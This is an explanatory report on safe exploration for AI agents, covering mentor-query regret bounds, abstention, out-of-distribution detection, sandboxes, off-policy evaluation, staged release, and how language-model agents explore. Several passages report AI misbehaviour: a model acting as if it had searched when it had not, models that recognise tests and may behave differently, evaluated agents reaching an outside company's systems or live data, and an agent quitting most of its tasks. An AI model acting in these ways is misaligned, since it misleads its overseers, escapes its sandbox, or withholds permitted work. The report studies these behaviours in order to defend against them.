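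Staying safe also keeps the agent's reward close to the mentor's. If there is a 3% chance that the agent ever ends up somewhere the mentor wouldn't have, it loses on average at most about 3% of the reward available over its life. That is the key step in how Plaut and colleagues get from avoiding catastrophe to a bound on regret, which here means the shortfall from what the mentor would have earned. Both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

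T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions, or how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The exponent is always below 1, so the agent asks in an ever smaller share of situations. But it gets very close to 1:

| Dimensions (n) | Exponent | Questions in a million steps, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 0.917 | 316,000 |
| 10 | 0.955 | 534,000 |
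| 100 | 0.995 | 934,000 |

With ten dimensions, the agent asks about more than half of its decisions, and the total added risk is about 53%. Getting that down to 3% would take a horizon of 10³³ steps. (A longer horizon lowers the total risk because the agent then uses a stricter threshold and asks more questions.)

The problem is that covering a space takes many more examples as the number of dimensions grows. With about ten evenly spaced questions, every point on a line is within a tenth of the line's length from a question the mentor has answered. The same spacing takes about 100 questions in a square and about ten billion in a ten-dimensional cube. Describing everything that could matter about a failed job takes far more than ten numbers, so the guarantee doesn't show that an operations agent could soon work without a mentor. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear"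 when n, the number of dimensions, is large, and say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting the agent with past data, which a company with years of repair records could supply, so that the mentor doesn't have to cover the whole space one question at a time.

### Doing better than the mentor

An agent that only matches its mentor may never find a better repair. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows that the agent can do better if the mentor never takes an action that destroys long-term value and, in every state, has at least a small chance of taking the best action.

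Kosoy's agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the mentor behaves, and it drops those that become too unlikely. It takes an action itself only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the mentor might have taken that action. Otherwise it lets the mentor decide. A mentor who chose at random among safe actions would get little reward, but the agent could still learn which actions are safe by watching the mentor, and which of those are best from the rewards.

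For an effective horizon of a million decisions, the agent hands over only about 32, ignoring constants. But the constants include the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5, so 100 hypotheses multiply that figure by 1,000. The regret bound grows by the same factor, to above a million, which is more than the agent could possibly lose. The proof also requires a finite number of states, but a deployed agent may never see exactly the same situation twice.

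Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop that requirement. Their agent keeps its most probable models of the world, adding them in order until their probabilities total, say, 95%. It then chooses the plan whose worst result across those models is best. It asks the mentor when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward than this cautious plan would.

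They prove that an agent that is pessimistic enough will probably never be the first to cause an event that hasn't happened before. The designers don't have to list the events they fear, because the proof covers any event that a program can recognise within the limits set for the agent's models. For example, one of the agent's models matches the true world exactly, except that all rewards are zero forever after the sales records are deleted. Until someone deletes the records, this model fits the evidence as well as the truth does. If the agent is pessimistic enough, the model stays on its list, and the worst case for deleting the records is a reward of zero, so the agent does something else or asks.

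How pessimistic is enough? In their bound, the chance of failure is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where β is the share of belief the agent covers, w is the probability it gave the true model at the start, and c is how probable the zero-reward model is relative to the true one. If w and c are both 1 in 1,000, keeping the chance of failure below 1% takes a β of 99.999999%. The agent then has to plan around some very far-fetched worlds. A long period in which the mentor makes the decisions would help, because it would raise w before the agent starts to act.

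The proof applies to any event that has never happened before, whether good or bad. Splitting a job into batches for the first time is such an event, so a very pessimistic agent leaves the first attempt to the engineer. After that, it can improve on what the engineer does. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0.5, and the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time. In general, though, the calculation is far too large for any computer, so for now designers can only approximate this kind of pessimism.

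### When the mentor is wrong

All of these results depend on the mentor. Suppose the mentor is an engineer who makes an irrecoverable mistake once in 100,000 decisions. Over a million decisions such a mistake is almost certain, and a guarantee that the agent will do nearly as well as the engineer doesn't protect against it. Plaut and colleagues reply that dangerous applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. That rule is sensible, but the company has to decide to follow it, and the agent's algorithm can't enforce it.

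Plaut and colleagues also assume in both papers that the mentor follows a fixed policy, but a tired engineer's thirtieth answer of the night may be worse than the first. The agent also asks the most questions when it is new, because everything is unfamiliar. A company can start the agent on a few jobs a night and add more as the questions become rarer.

A mentor whose errors follow a pattern can do more harm than one whose errors are random. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulated agents that use Thompson sampling and learn from an expert's data. When the expert's wrong choices were random, the agent did no worse than it would have without an expert. It could end up with more regret than it had without one if the expert's choices mostly suited a different world. An engineer could mislead an agent in this way by giving consistent but wrong answers based on how the storage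 was set up last year.

It is also safer for the agent to ask "What would you do here?" than "May I do this?", though the first question takes the mentor longer to answer. A mentor may never take a dangerous series of actions, simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger when someone else proposes it. Cohen and colleagues give this as a reason to have the mentor choose the action instead of watching for bad ones. For example, many engineers might approve a clean-up script that follows hidden links into a live project, though few would write one.

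### Doing nothing instead

Sometimes an agent has nobody to ask, for example when a company runs thousands of agents and can't give each one a supervisor. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain. At each step it sees a situation and either abstains, which scores 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works in the most familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from that situation. The agent sees the policy's result only when it commits, so it learns nothing by abstaining.

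The agent provably has to be cautious. Suppose committing earns 1 − L × distance, where distance measures how strange the situation is. Suppose also that situations are at distance 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 4 an eighth of the time, and so on. Each of these distances adds 0.5 to the average, so the average distance is infinite. An agent that always commits on its first step, as many bandit algorithms do to try everything once, then has an infinite expected loss from that step. Real losses are finite, but if an agent ignores how strange a situation is, its expected loss is limited only by how strange the situations it meets are.

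Even a cautious agent can't always keep its regret low. Suppose an agent will make 1,000 decisions, all in situations at distance 1,000, and L is 1. In one possible world committing always earns 1, and in another it always loses 999. The two worlds are equally likely and, as in Heaven or Hell, the agent can't tell which one it is in until it commits. It can safely decline, but then it earns nothing and learns nothing. Committing even once has an expected regret of about 500. Never committing also has an expected regret of 500, because there is a 50% chance that the agent is passing up 1,000 successes. Either way, its regret is proportional to the number of decisions.

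Between these extremes the agent can learn. The algorithm from Liaw and Plaut draws a trusted region around the familiar situation, with a radius of ln T, and divides it into small cubes. At each step the agent

1. abstains if the situation is outside the trusted region,
2. abstains if past results show that committing in this cube loses on average, even on an optimistic estimate, and
3. otherwise commits and records the result.

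Inside the region the agent explores quite boldly, because it knows how much it can lose. For a million decisions the radius is about 14, so with L = 1 a single commitment loses at most about 14 on average. Regret grows more slowly than T for any fixed mix of situations, and it has two parts. One is the price of learning within the region, which is of the order of

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1)

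and the other is the reward the agent passes up outside it.

The formula gives a useful bound on regret only over a long horizon. With one dimension, a million decisions and all constants set to 1, the bound is 1.9 million, while an agent that never acts has a regret of at most one million. The bound falls below the maximum regret of never acting only at around 24 million decisions, or later with more dimensions. The agent may do much better in practice than the bound suggests.

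The model also doesn't fully capture a mistake like destroying a record. A loss of 1,000 ruins a run of 1,000 decisions, but an agent with a million decisions ahead of it could make up that loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their errors are irreparable only relative to a fixed horizon, and they suggest studying states the agent can't escape.

### When stopping does harm

The assumption most likely to fail is that abstaining scores 0. In November 2026, Waymo paused its service in San Francisco during a storm. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several of its driverless cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. A stopped car is safer for its passengers than one in deep water, but it can block an ambulance.

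If stopping does a known and limited amount of harm, the theory needs only a small change. Suppose leaving a job for the engineer has a reward of −2. The agent can measure every reward relative to that, so committing makes sense whenever its expected reward is above −2. If stopping can be disastrous, as it would be halfway through an operation, the agent has no safe action, just like in Heaven or Hell. The company then has to create a safe way to stop before deploying the agent, such as having a surgeon stand by or sending the cars back to the depot when a storm is forecast.

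An agent can also stop too often. When Bonagiri and colleagues gave GPT-4o detailed instructions to quit when in doubt, it quit 58% of its tasks. Its safety score rose from 0.89 to 1.87 out of 3, but its helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85. That loss of helpfulness may not be worth it when the agent risks only a late report, but it is easy to accept when an action could destroy the sales records.

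### Recognising the unfamiliar

The agent has to notice that a situation is unfamiliar before it can ask or abstain. The algorithm in the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues needs exact distances between situations, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has built such a detector.

Many existing detectors measure something other than unfamiliarity. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines two common examples. One flags an input when the model is uncertain about it, and the other when the model's internal description of it is far from those of its training examples. But an operations agent that has seen 10,000 crashes may still be unsure whether the latest one comes from low memory or a corrupt file, though nothing about it is new. It may also be sure that an unfamiliar live database is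 a test one. The paper finds that larger models, more data and combinations of the two methods don't solve the problem.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that in some settings no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs, and gives conditions under which one can. If the same input can come from either a familiar or an unfamiliar source, no detector can always be right. But *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that learning can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, because the learner sees only familiar examples and has to guess where they end.

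Plaut and colleagues point out that their agent only needs to notice that a new situation is far from the old ones, which should be easier than understanding it. A detector that misses some unfamiliar situations can still prevent most of the harm. Suppose an agent meets 10,000 unfamiliar situations, and acting in any of them carries a 0.1% chance of ruin. If it acts in all of them, its chance of survival is about 1 in 22,000. If a detector catches 99% of them, and the agent asks for help or abstains in those, it acts in only 100 and its chance of survival is about 90%.

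The same detector also raises false alarms. If it flags 5% of familiar situations, the agent will ask 50,000 needless questions for every million of them. The calculation also assumes that the situations the detector misses are no more dangerous than the ones it catches. That may be too optimistic, since a live database can be dangerous precisely because it looks like a test one. For actions such as bulk deletion, the agent should ask or check first, however familiar the situation seems.

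## How much can be learned before real users are exposed?

An agent that always asks before a bulk deletion may never learn for itself which deletions are safe. A developer can let it learn this on a copy of the system, where a wrong deletion destroys nothing that anyone needs. The developer can then study records of past jobs and run the agent alongside the default without carrying out its choices. Users are at risk only in the last step, when the developer releases the agent to a small share of them.

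### Practising on a copy

A sandbox is an isolated copy of a system in which an agent can act freely. A simulator imitates the parts that the developer can't copy, such as another company's payment service. The operations agent could try the batch repair on 500 old failed jobs in a sandbox. If the sandbox behaves like the real system, this test would measure the repair's success rate to within about four percentage points and use only computing time.

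An agent can also bring general lessons out of a sandbox. Ye and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, notes that language models had written while exploring for up to 100 steps. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised Qwen3-4B's success rate by 8.6 percentage points on average, but its own notes lowered it by 2.2.

Realistic simulations are hard to build. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, wanted to test a new programming agent on tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Giving an unreleased model live tools could cause the harm they were trying to predict, so they had another language model write the tools' replies. At first, a judge model that compared a real run with a simulated one picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original run, the code as it stood at the time,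 a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, and 50% would mean the judge did no better than chance.

A realistic test can still give a wrong forecast. Williams and colleagues also took old ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to predict how often it would misbehave after release. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on a set of difficult prompts. Predicted frequencies were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Even a fivefold error matters if the predicted risk of overwriting sales figures is 0.1% and the real risk is 0.5%. One prediction was 21 times too low. GPT-5.4 was predicted to use its web browser as a calculator, while acting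 as if it had run a search, 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but it did so about 35 times. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test setup and the real one.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional test runs as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Replayed conversations looked much more like real use than traditional tests did. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model acts differently in it, but a developer can't assume that it acts the same. Running more tests may not help. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it thinks it is in a test, that limits how much all the tests together can reveal.

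A sandbox limits the harm from mistakes only if it is isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that OpenAI agents under evaluation reached an outside company's systems in July 2026. PocketOS's agent was also working in a test environment when it found a token that worked on live data. The developer should keep live credentials out of the sandbox and block its connections to other systems.

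### What logs can show

A company may already have thousands of records of real jobs, and studying them puts no job at risk. But the records only show how the old agent's choices turned out, so the developer has to estimate how a new policy would have done. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation.

Suppose the old agent used the batch repair at random on 10% of small jobs and 1% of large ones, and the log covers 10,000 jobs of each size:

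| Size of job | Batch repairs | Successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 | 900 | 10 | 9,000 |
| Large | 100 | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |

The plain success rate is 950 out of 1,100, or 86%. This is too high because most of the trials were on small, easy jobs. Importance weighting corrects for this by dividing each result by the chance that the old agent would take that action. An action that the agent took 1% of the time gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100, because each trial stands in for 100 similar jobs. The corrected estimate is

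(9,000 + 5,000)/20,000 = 70%

Large weights also magnify luck. Just five more successes on large jobs would raise the estimate by 2.5 percentage points.

If the old agent had never used batches, the log would have no batch results to weight. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) point out in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that importance weighting then underestimates the new policy's performance. Suppose the log contains only default repairs, which worked 70% of the time, and the new policy would use batches on half of the jobs. Each logged job gets a weight of 0.5, so the estimated success rate is 35%, even if batches always work.

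A small amount of randomness among safe actions is therefore valuable. Suppose an alternative repair works 65% of the time and the default 70%. Using the alternative on a random 2% of 10,000 jobs causes ten more failures on average, but the developer can then use the log to evaluate ideas nobody had when the agent made its choices, such as using the alternative only on large jobs. For this, the agent must record the probability of each choice. Thompson sampling provides these probabilities, but a UCB rule chooses without randomness.

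Random choices also prevent the bias that arises when users choose a language model themselves. For example, people who like short summaries may pick a model known for them and rate it highly, which makes it look better than it would be for users overall. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) prove in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that a small experiment with randomly assigned models, plus a program that reruns each model on stored inputs, is enough to identify each model's average value. The large log of users' own choices can then make the estimate more precise, but it can't replace the experiment. The proof covers only single replies, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose actions change what it sees next.

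Long tasks are much harder to evaluate because the weights multiply. If the old agent had a 50% chance of taking each step that the new one takes, a ten-step task has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a 30-step task has a weight of over a billion. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that weights for language-model agents spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Plain importance weighting tended to rank the agents in the wrong order, with an average correlation of −0.61 with their true ranking. The paper instead used a model trained on old logs to predict how the environment would respond to a new agent, which raised the correlation to 0.82. But most of the agents in the test were copies of a few agents with different amounts of random behaviour added, and the correlation measures how well the method ranks agents,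 not how accurately it predicts their success rates. The method may help a developer decide which agent to try next, but it can't show that the agent is safe.

Many language models don't provide the probabilities of their replies. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) works without these probabilities by matching a new model's replies to human-rated replies with similar meanings. For the operations agent, a simpler solution is to use an ordinary program, which can choose a repair at random and record the probability of that choice. The language model can then carry out the repair.

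### Changing only what the evidence supports

Thomas and colleagues use importance weighting to decide whether to replace a policy. The company sets a minimum performance, such as that of its current policy, and an accepted chance of error, δ. Their algorithm

1. sets aside four fifths of the logged attempts for a final test,
2. uses the rest to choose one candidate policy,
3. calculates a lower bound on the candidate's performance from the test data, and
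4. returns the candidate if the bound meets the minimum, or "No Solution Found" if it doesn't.

The separate test data matter because an algorithm that checks many policies against the same records will probably find one that looks good by luck.

One test was Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. With 50 logged attempts, the strictest version of the algorithm never changed the policy, but with 900 it found an improvement. Versions that relied on statistical approximations needed less data. Across all the problems, the algorithm wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time, below the 5% allowed.

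Repeating the test adds risk. The original paper put the total chance of accepting a bad policy at no more than 2δ, but Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ for k rounds in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With a δ of 5%, ten rounds carry a risk of up to 50%. A company that wants to test a new policy every week for a year, at a total risk of 5%, needs a δ of about 0.1%.

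*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents a method that decides action by action whether a new policy can depart from the default, instead of accepting or rejecting the whole policy. The method counts how often each action appears in the log for each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must take that action in that situation exactly as often as the default did. Suppose the threshold is 20, and the log has 35 batch repairs on large jobs but only four on small ones. The agent can start using batches more often on large jobs if they have worked well, but it must use them as often as before on small jobs, even if all four repairs succeeded.

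Laroche and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 squares where moves sometimes went in the wrong direction, repeating the experiment with 100,000 random logs. On average, ordinary learning did better than the default, but its worst 1% of runs were very bad, sometimes even with large logs. The default took some actions so rarely that the log held only one or two results for them, and the ordinary algorithm based its plans on lucky results. With a threshold of 20, the new method was safe even in the worst 1% of runs.

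A formal guarantee needs far more data. According to a formula in the paper, it would take about eight million records of every action in every square to be 95% sure that ordinary learning scores no more than 0.1 below the default on this small grid. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) reduces the data needed by using what the developer already knows about the problem's structure. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends safe improvement to neural networks by keeping each new policy close to the current one.

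*NLPG* (2026) takes a similar approach to improving a language-model agent's instructions. The system diagnoses failures in completed tasks, proposes corrections, and filters out unsafe or overly specific ones. The agent keeps its current instructions unless the new ones pass a selection test.

### Running silently beside the default

In silent running, or shadow mode, a new agent receives real inputs and records what it would do, while the default does the work. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests this for high-risk medical uses, because staff can judge the system's accuracy without putting patients at risk.

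Real inputs can quickly expose problems that earlier tests missed. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that monitors a language-model agent system for signs of fabricated text. On its first silent run, the program raised a false alarm about star ratings that were repetitive for a legitimate reason. Had it been live, the false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the problem that day, and the next 26 days passed without an alarm. That is evidence against frequent false alarms, but it doesn't show that the program would catch a real fabrication. The developers tested that separately.

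Running the operations agent silently would show which repair it would choose, but not whether the repair would work. An engineer could notice that a proposed command would delete the wrong folder. But the agent never responds to the results of its own actions, and testing whether batches would have fixed the job still requires a clone.

### Releasing to a few users

In a staged release, the company gives the new version to a small share of users, then to more users if the results are good. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5% to 10% of traffic, watching it for 24 to 48 hours, and returning to the old version immediately if quality drops.

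If each job has a probability p of causing a disaster, the chance that n jobs all avoid one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n jobs without a disaster, the company can be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. Ruling out a disaster rate of 1 in 10,000 at that confidence takes about 30,000 jobs without a disaster, or about 47,000 if one occurs.

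The rule works well for more than 30 trials. For any number of trials n, *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the bound 1 − δ^(1/n), where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For the monitoring program's 26 days without an alarm, the bound is 11% at 95% confidence, so the program could still raise a false alarm as often as every nine or ten days.

Now suppose a repair product handles a million jobs a week, and the company tries a new version for one week without seeing a disaster:

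| Share of jobs | Trials in the week | Highest disaster rate still plausible | Disasters per week at that rate after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 300 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 60 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 30 |

A 1% release is large enough to detect ordinary changes in quality. If it handles 10,000 jobs in a week, a fall in the success rate from 70% to 68% would almost certainly show up. But if the new version destroys a customer's records on average once in every 10,000 jobs, there is a 37% chance that no records are lost that week. After full release, it would destroy about 100 customers' records a week.

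The figure of 300 would be about the same for a product ten times as large, because the company would have ten times as many trials but also ten times as many jobs at risk. For a small product with 1,000 jobs a week, a 1% release covers only ten of them and may reveal almost nothing.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and that someone notices every failure. If the week's 10,000 jobs come from 20 customers, and the danger depends on how each customer has set up its storage, the jobs test only 20 setups. If the company notices only half of the disasters, the bound doubles to 6/n. A problem that appears only at the end of the month may not show up in that week.

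Some risks are too rare for any test of practical size to detect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows that for any limit on the number of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which a test with no failures is not informative evidence of safety. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest choosing conversations where failure is more likely and then correcting for that choice, which is another use of importance weighting. This works only if the developer has some idea of which conversations those are.

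A small release also limits the damage a problem does before the company stops it. If the version that destroys records once in 10,000 jobs is running everywhere, and the company takes a day to notice the first loss and shut that version down, about 14 more customers will lose their records. With a 1% release, the expected number is 0.14. The first customer's records are still lost, so the company needs a working backup before the first real trial.

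## How well do today's language-model agents explore?

Before releasing an agent, developers need to know whether it can work out how an unfamiliar system behaves, whether it tries alternatives when it should, and whether it becomes more careful when mistakes would do more harm. A model can do very well on one of these and badly on another. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, for example, Harris and Slivkins (2026) tested exploring and exploiting separately. Reasoning models showed the most promise at exploiting, though they were still too slow or expensive for many uses.

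### Settling on one option too early

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, March 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek on a simple bandit problem. The model chose between planets X and Y 100 times, and each visit either found gold or didn't. Before each choice, the model saw the results of its earlier visits. It had to answer with a single letter, so it had no room to reason. The researchers ran each version 200 times.

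In one version, both planets had gold 25% of the time. With the least random settings, DeepSeek chose the same planet on at least 80% of trials in 97% of runs, Gemini in 95% and GPT-4.1 in 90%. The models almost always started with X and tended to stay there if they found gold early. After a failed visit, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 9%. Averaged over all runs, the choices looked fairly balanced because the models stuck to X in some runs and Y in others.

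This persistence didn't reduce the gold they found, since the planets were equally good. In the other version, X had gold 75% of the time and Y 25%, so always choosing X was the best strategy. The models chose X on 95% to 98% of trials and found gold about 73 or 74 times, compared with an average of 75 for a player who always chose X. Their habit of starting with X helped. They rarely went back to check Y, which would have mattered if the odds had changed.

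To explain the pattern, Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model in which each planet has a value V. After a visit with result r, the value changes to

V + A × (r − V)

and the chance of choosing Y is 1/(1 + e^(−τD)), where D is Y's value minus X's. The fitted learning rate A was low, and τ, which measures how strictly choices follow the values, was almost at 5, the highest value the researchers allowed. But this doesn't fully explain the stubbornness. If the values are 0.25 and 0, a τ of 5 still picks the lower-valued planet 22% of the time, and the language models switched far less often than that. They may also have had a habit of repeating their last answer, which Wang and colleagues suggest adding to the model.

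Settling early does more harm when the options are close in quality. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (July 2026), Choi, Li and colleagues had an agent assign 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two other agents. One was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the assigning agent could see how each had done so far. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each did this in 30 runs. They tended to settle on one agent within the first few questions and keep it until the end. They often chose the worse one, which means about five fewer correct answers over 50 questions.

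Some wrong choices were unavoidable. Even if an agent gives each peer 25 questions, the better peer comes out ahead only about 72% of the time. But that is a reason to keep testing both, because a few rounds are far too few to rule one out.

In larger tests, Choi and colleagues told models to balance trying new peers against using good ones, but the models often did worse than if they had chosen peers at random. Results improved substantially when an upper-confidence-bound program chose the peer and the language model did the rest.

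Models can also err in the other direction. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (October 2026) gave five models a fixed number of noisy laboratory measurements in a simulation. Three models spent most of them re-testing candidates they had already measured. In one simulated setting, another model trusted single readings, and all five chose worse candidates than a basic scripted strategy did. The models that re-tested too much lacked new candidates worth trying. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the re-testing and, on real protein data, helped two of them choose much better. An operations agent that keeps returning to the same repair might likewise need a list of other repairs more than encouragement to explore.

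Training can also weaken the tendency to explore. When Ye and colleagues let Qwen3-4B look around without a task, it found 28.5% of the important places, objects and states. After training to complete tasks, it found 18.8%.

### Why a higher temperature isn't Thompson sampling

Raising a model's temperature makes its answers more random, so it might seem an easy way to get more exploration. At temperature T, the model raises the probability of each possible next piece of text to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the operations agent's model chooses among three answers:

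| Next action | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun on a larger machine | 98.9% | 88.3% |
| Split into batches | 1.0% | 8.9% |
| Delete old files | 0.1% | 2.8% |

The higher temperature makes the agent try batches about nine times as often, but it also makes it delete files 28 times as often.

Thompson sampling is random because the agent is uncertain about success rates, and it becomes less random as results come in. A language model's probabilities measure how likely each answer is as a continuation of the text. The record of past results can change these probabilities, but nothing ensures that they match each repair's chance of being the best one.

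When Wang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 on the planets with 75% and 25% odds, Gemini's finds dropped from 74 to 50. It chose the better planet only 65% of the time and switched planets after 32% of its successful visits, which looks more like noise than exploration. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to invalid answers, which occurred on about 2% of trials. But those could explain at most about two of the lost finds, so most of the drop must come from choosing the worse planet.

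Arumugam and Griffiths came closer to real Thompson sampling in 2025 by dividing it among three calls to a language model. The agent keeps a written summary of what it knows and how uncertain it is. For each attempt,

1. one call reads the summary and writes a single plausible hypothesis about how the world works,
2. another chooses the actions that would be best if the hypothesis were true, and
3. a third updates the summary with the results.

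In a test with GPT-4o on a bandit problem, one action worked 60% of the time and the other four each worked 40% of the time. Over 100 decisions, the agent had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling when the first call used a temperature of 1.2. At a temperature of 1, the hypothesis often just favoured the action with the most successes so far, so the agent behaved greedily. The higher temperature helped by varying the hypothesis, which the agent then acted on consistently.

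For simple success rates, a few lines of ordinary code can do the same job more reliably. The language version is more useful when the uncertainty is hard to put into numbers. It did better than three other agent designs at finding a three-digit lock code within eight attempts and a five-letter word within six. But in a customer-service test, the model's initial list of possible causes sometimes left out the real one, and the method cannot correct that. GPT-4o also failed on a small problem where actions had random effects on the agent's position. A stronger model, o1-mini, did about as well as the classic algorithm on that problem, but planning problems returned in a larger version.

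### Can a model follow a rule for randomising?

A company could instead tell its agent to try the new repair on a random 10% of jobs. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested instructions of this kind in November 2026 on GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open-weight models. The model had to choose one letter with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%, and another letter otherwise.

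When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini always chose the likelier letter, and Luna did so in 954 of 960 answers. An operations agent that followed the 10% rule this way would never try the new repair. People tend to make the opposite mistake, choosing each option in proportion to its probability when they should always choose the likelier one.

Foster also let the models see their earlier choices. When the letters were supposed to be equally likely, five of the six models switched letters on at least 80% of consecutive choices, which is too regular to be random. With unequal probabilities, the three frontier models still chose the likelier letter almost every time. Gemma 4, an open-weight model, filled a quota. When it was supposed to choose a letter a third of the time, 44 of its 48 sequences had that letter exactly three times in ten. A quota would be good enough for many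 trials of a repair, unless the jobs also follow a regular pattern.

A tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1 cut the average gap between the stated and actual frequencies from 16.8 to 2.1 percentage points for Haiku, from 18.7 to 2.7 for Luna and from 15.5 to 3.0 for Gemini. Even perfect randomising would leave a gap of about 2.5 points with samples of this size.

But models don't always use the tool when the decision to randomise is theirs. Foster tested this with matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two players' choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Each needs to be unpredictable. If the first player chooses Top with probability p, the second player's expected prize is

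p + 2(1 − p) for one choice and 2p + (1 − p) for the other

in units of the basic prize. These are equal only when p is 0.5, so at any other value the second player can take advantage. That remains true when the first player's own prize for matching on Top goes up, because the second player's prizes haven't changed.

Without the random-number tool, all six models chose Top at least 95% of the time when its prize was eight times the basic one. In an earlier experiment, 96% of people made the same choice. With the tool available, Gemini drew a random number every time when the prize was twice the basic one, but only 38% of the time when it was eight times the basic one. Gemma's use of the tool fell from 98% to 7% when the prize rose. An operations agent might similarly skip the random draw when one repair looks much better, which is another reason to leave the draw to an ordinary program.

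### Finding out how something works

Language models have become much better at exploring unfamiliar environments. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (April 2026), Park, Kim and colleagues tested 13 models on grid maps. The agent could see only where it had been and which neighbouring squares it could enter. It had to find tasks hidden on the map and complete them in the right order.

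Their measure counts a step as an error if no sensible strategy would include it. A step is always an error if it takes the agent no closer to any unvisited square or unfinished task that would be useful at that point. When there are several useful destinations, a step can also be an error because the agent is going in circles. To detect this, the researchers look at the agent's path since it last made progress and calculate

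S = (E − V + 1) + e + n

where V is the number of different squares on the path and E is the number of different links between them, so that E − V + 1 counts closed loops. The other two terms count how often the agent used the same link (e) or square (n) more than twice. A step that increases S is an error. It counts as an exploration error if the agent needed to explore, an exploitation error if it needed to use what it knew, and both if either would have helped.

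Exploration errors almost completely predicted which models succeeded, with an R² of 0.947 (1 would be a perfect fit), while exploitation errors predicted almost nothing. This partly reflects the design of the test, because an agent can't complete a task it hasn't found. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but Claude tended to head straight for known targets, whereas Gemini kept passing through unvisited squares on the way. The measure never counts entering an unvisited square as an error. That makes sense on a harmless map, but not on a live system where entering a new square would mean running an untested command.

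GPT-4.1 made fewer exploration errors and reached its highest success rate when told to prioritise exploration. A similar instruction didn't help in the delegation tests, possibly because choosing a peer requires weighing noisy results, while an unvisited square is easy to identify.

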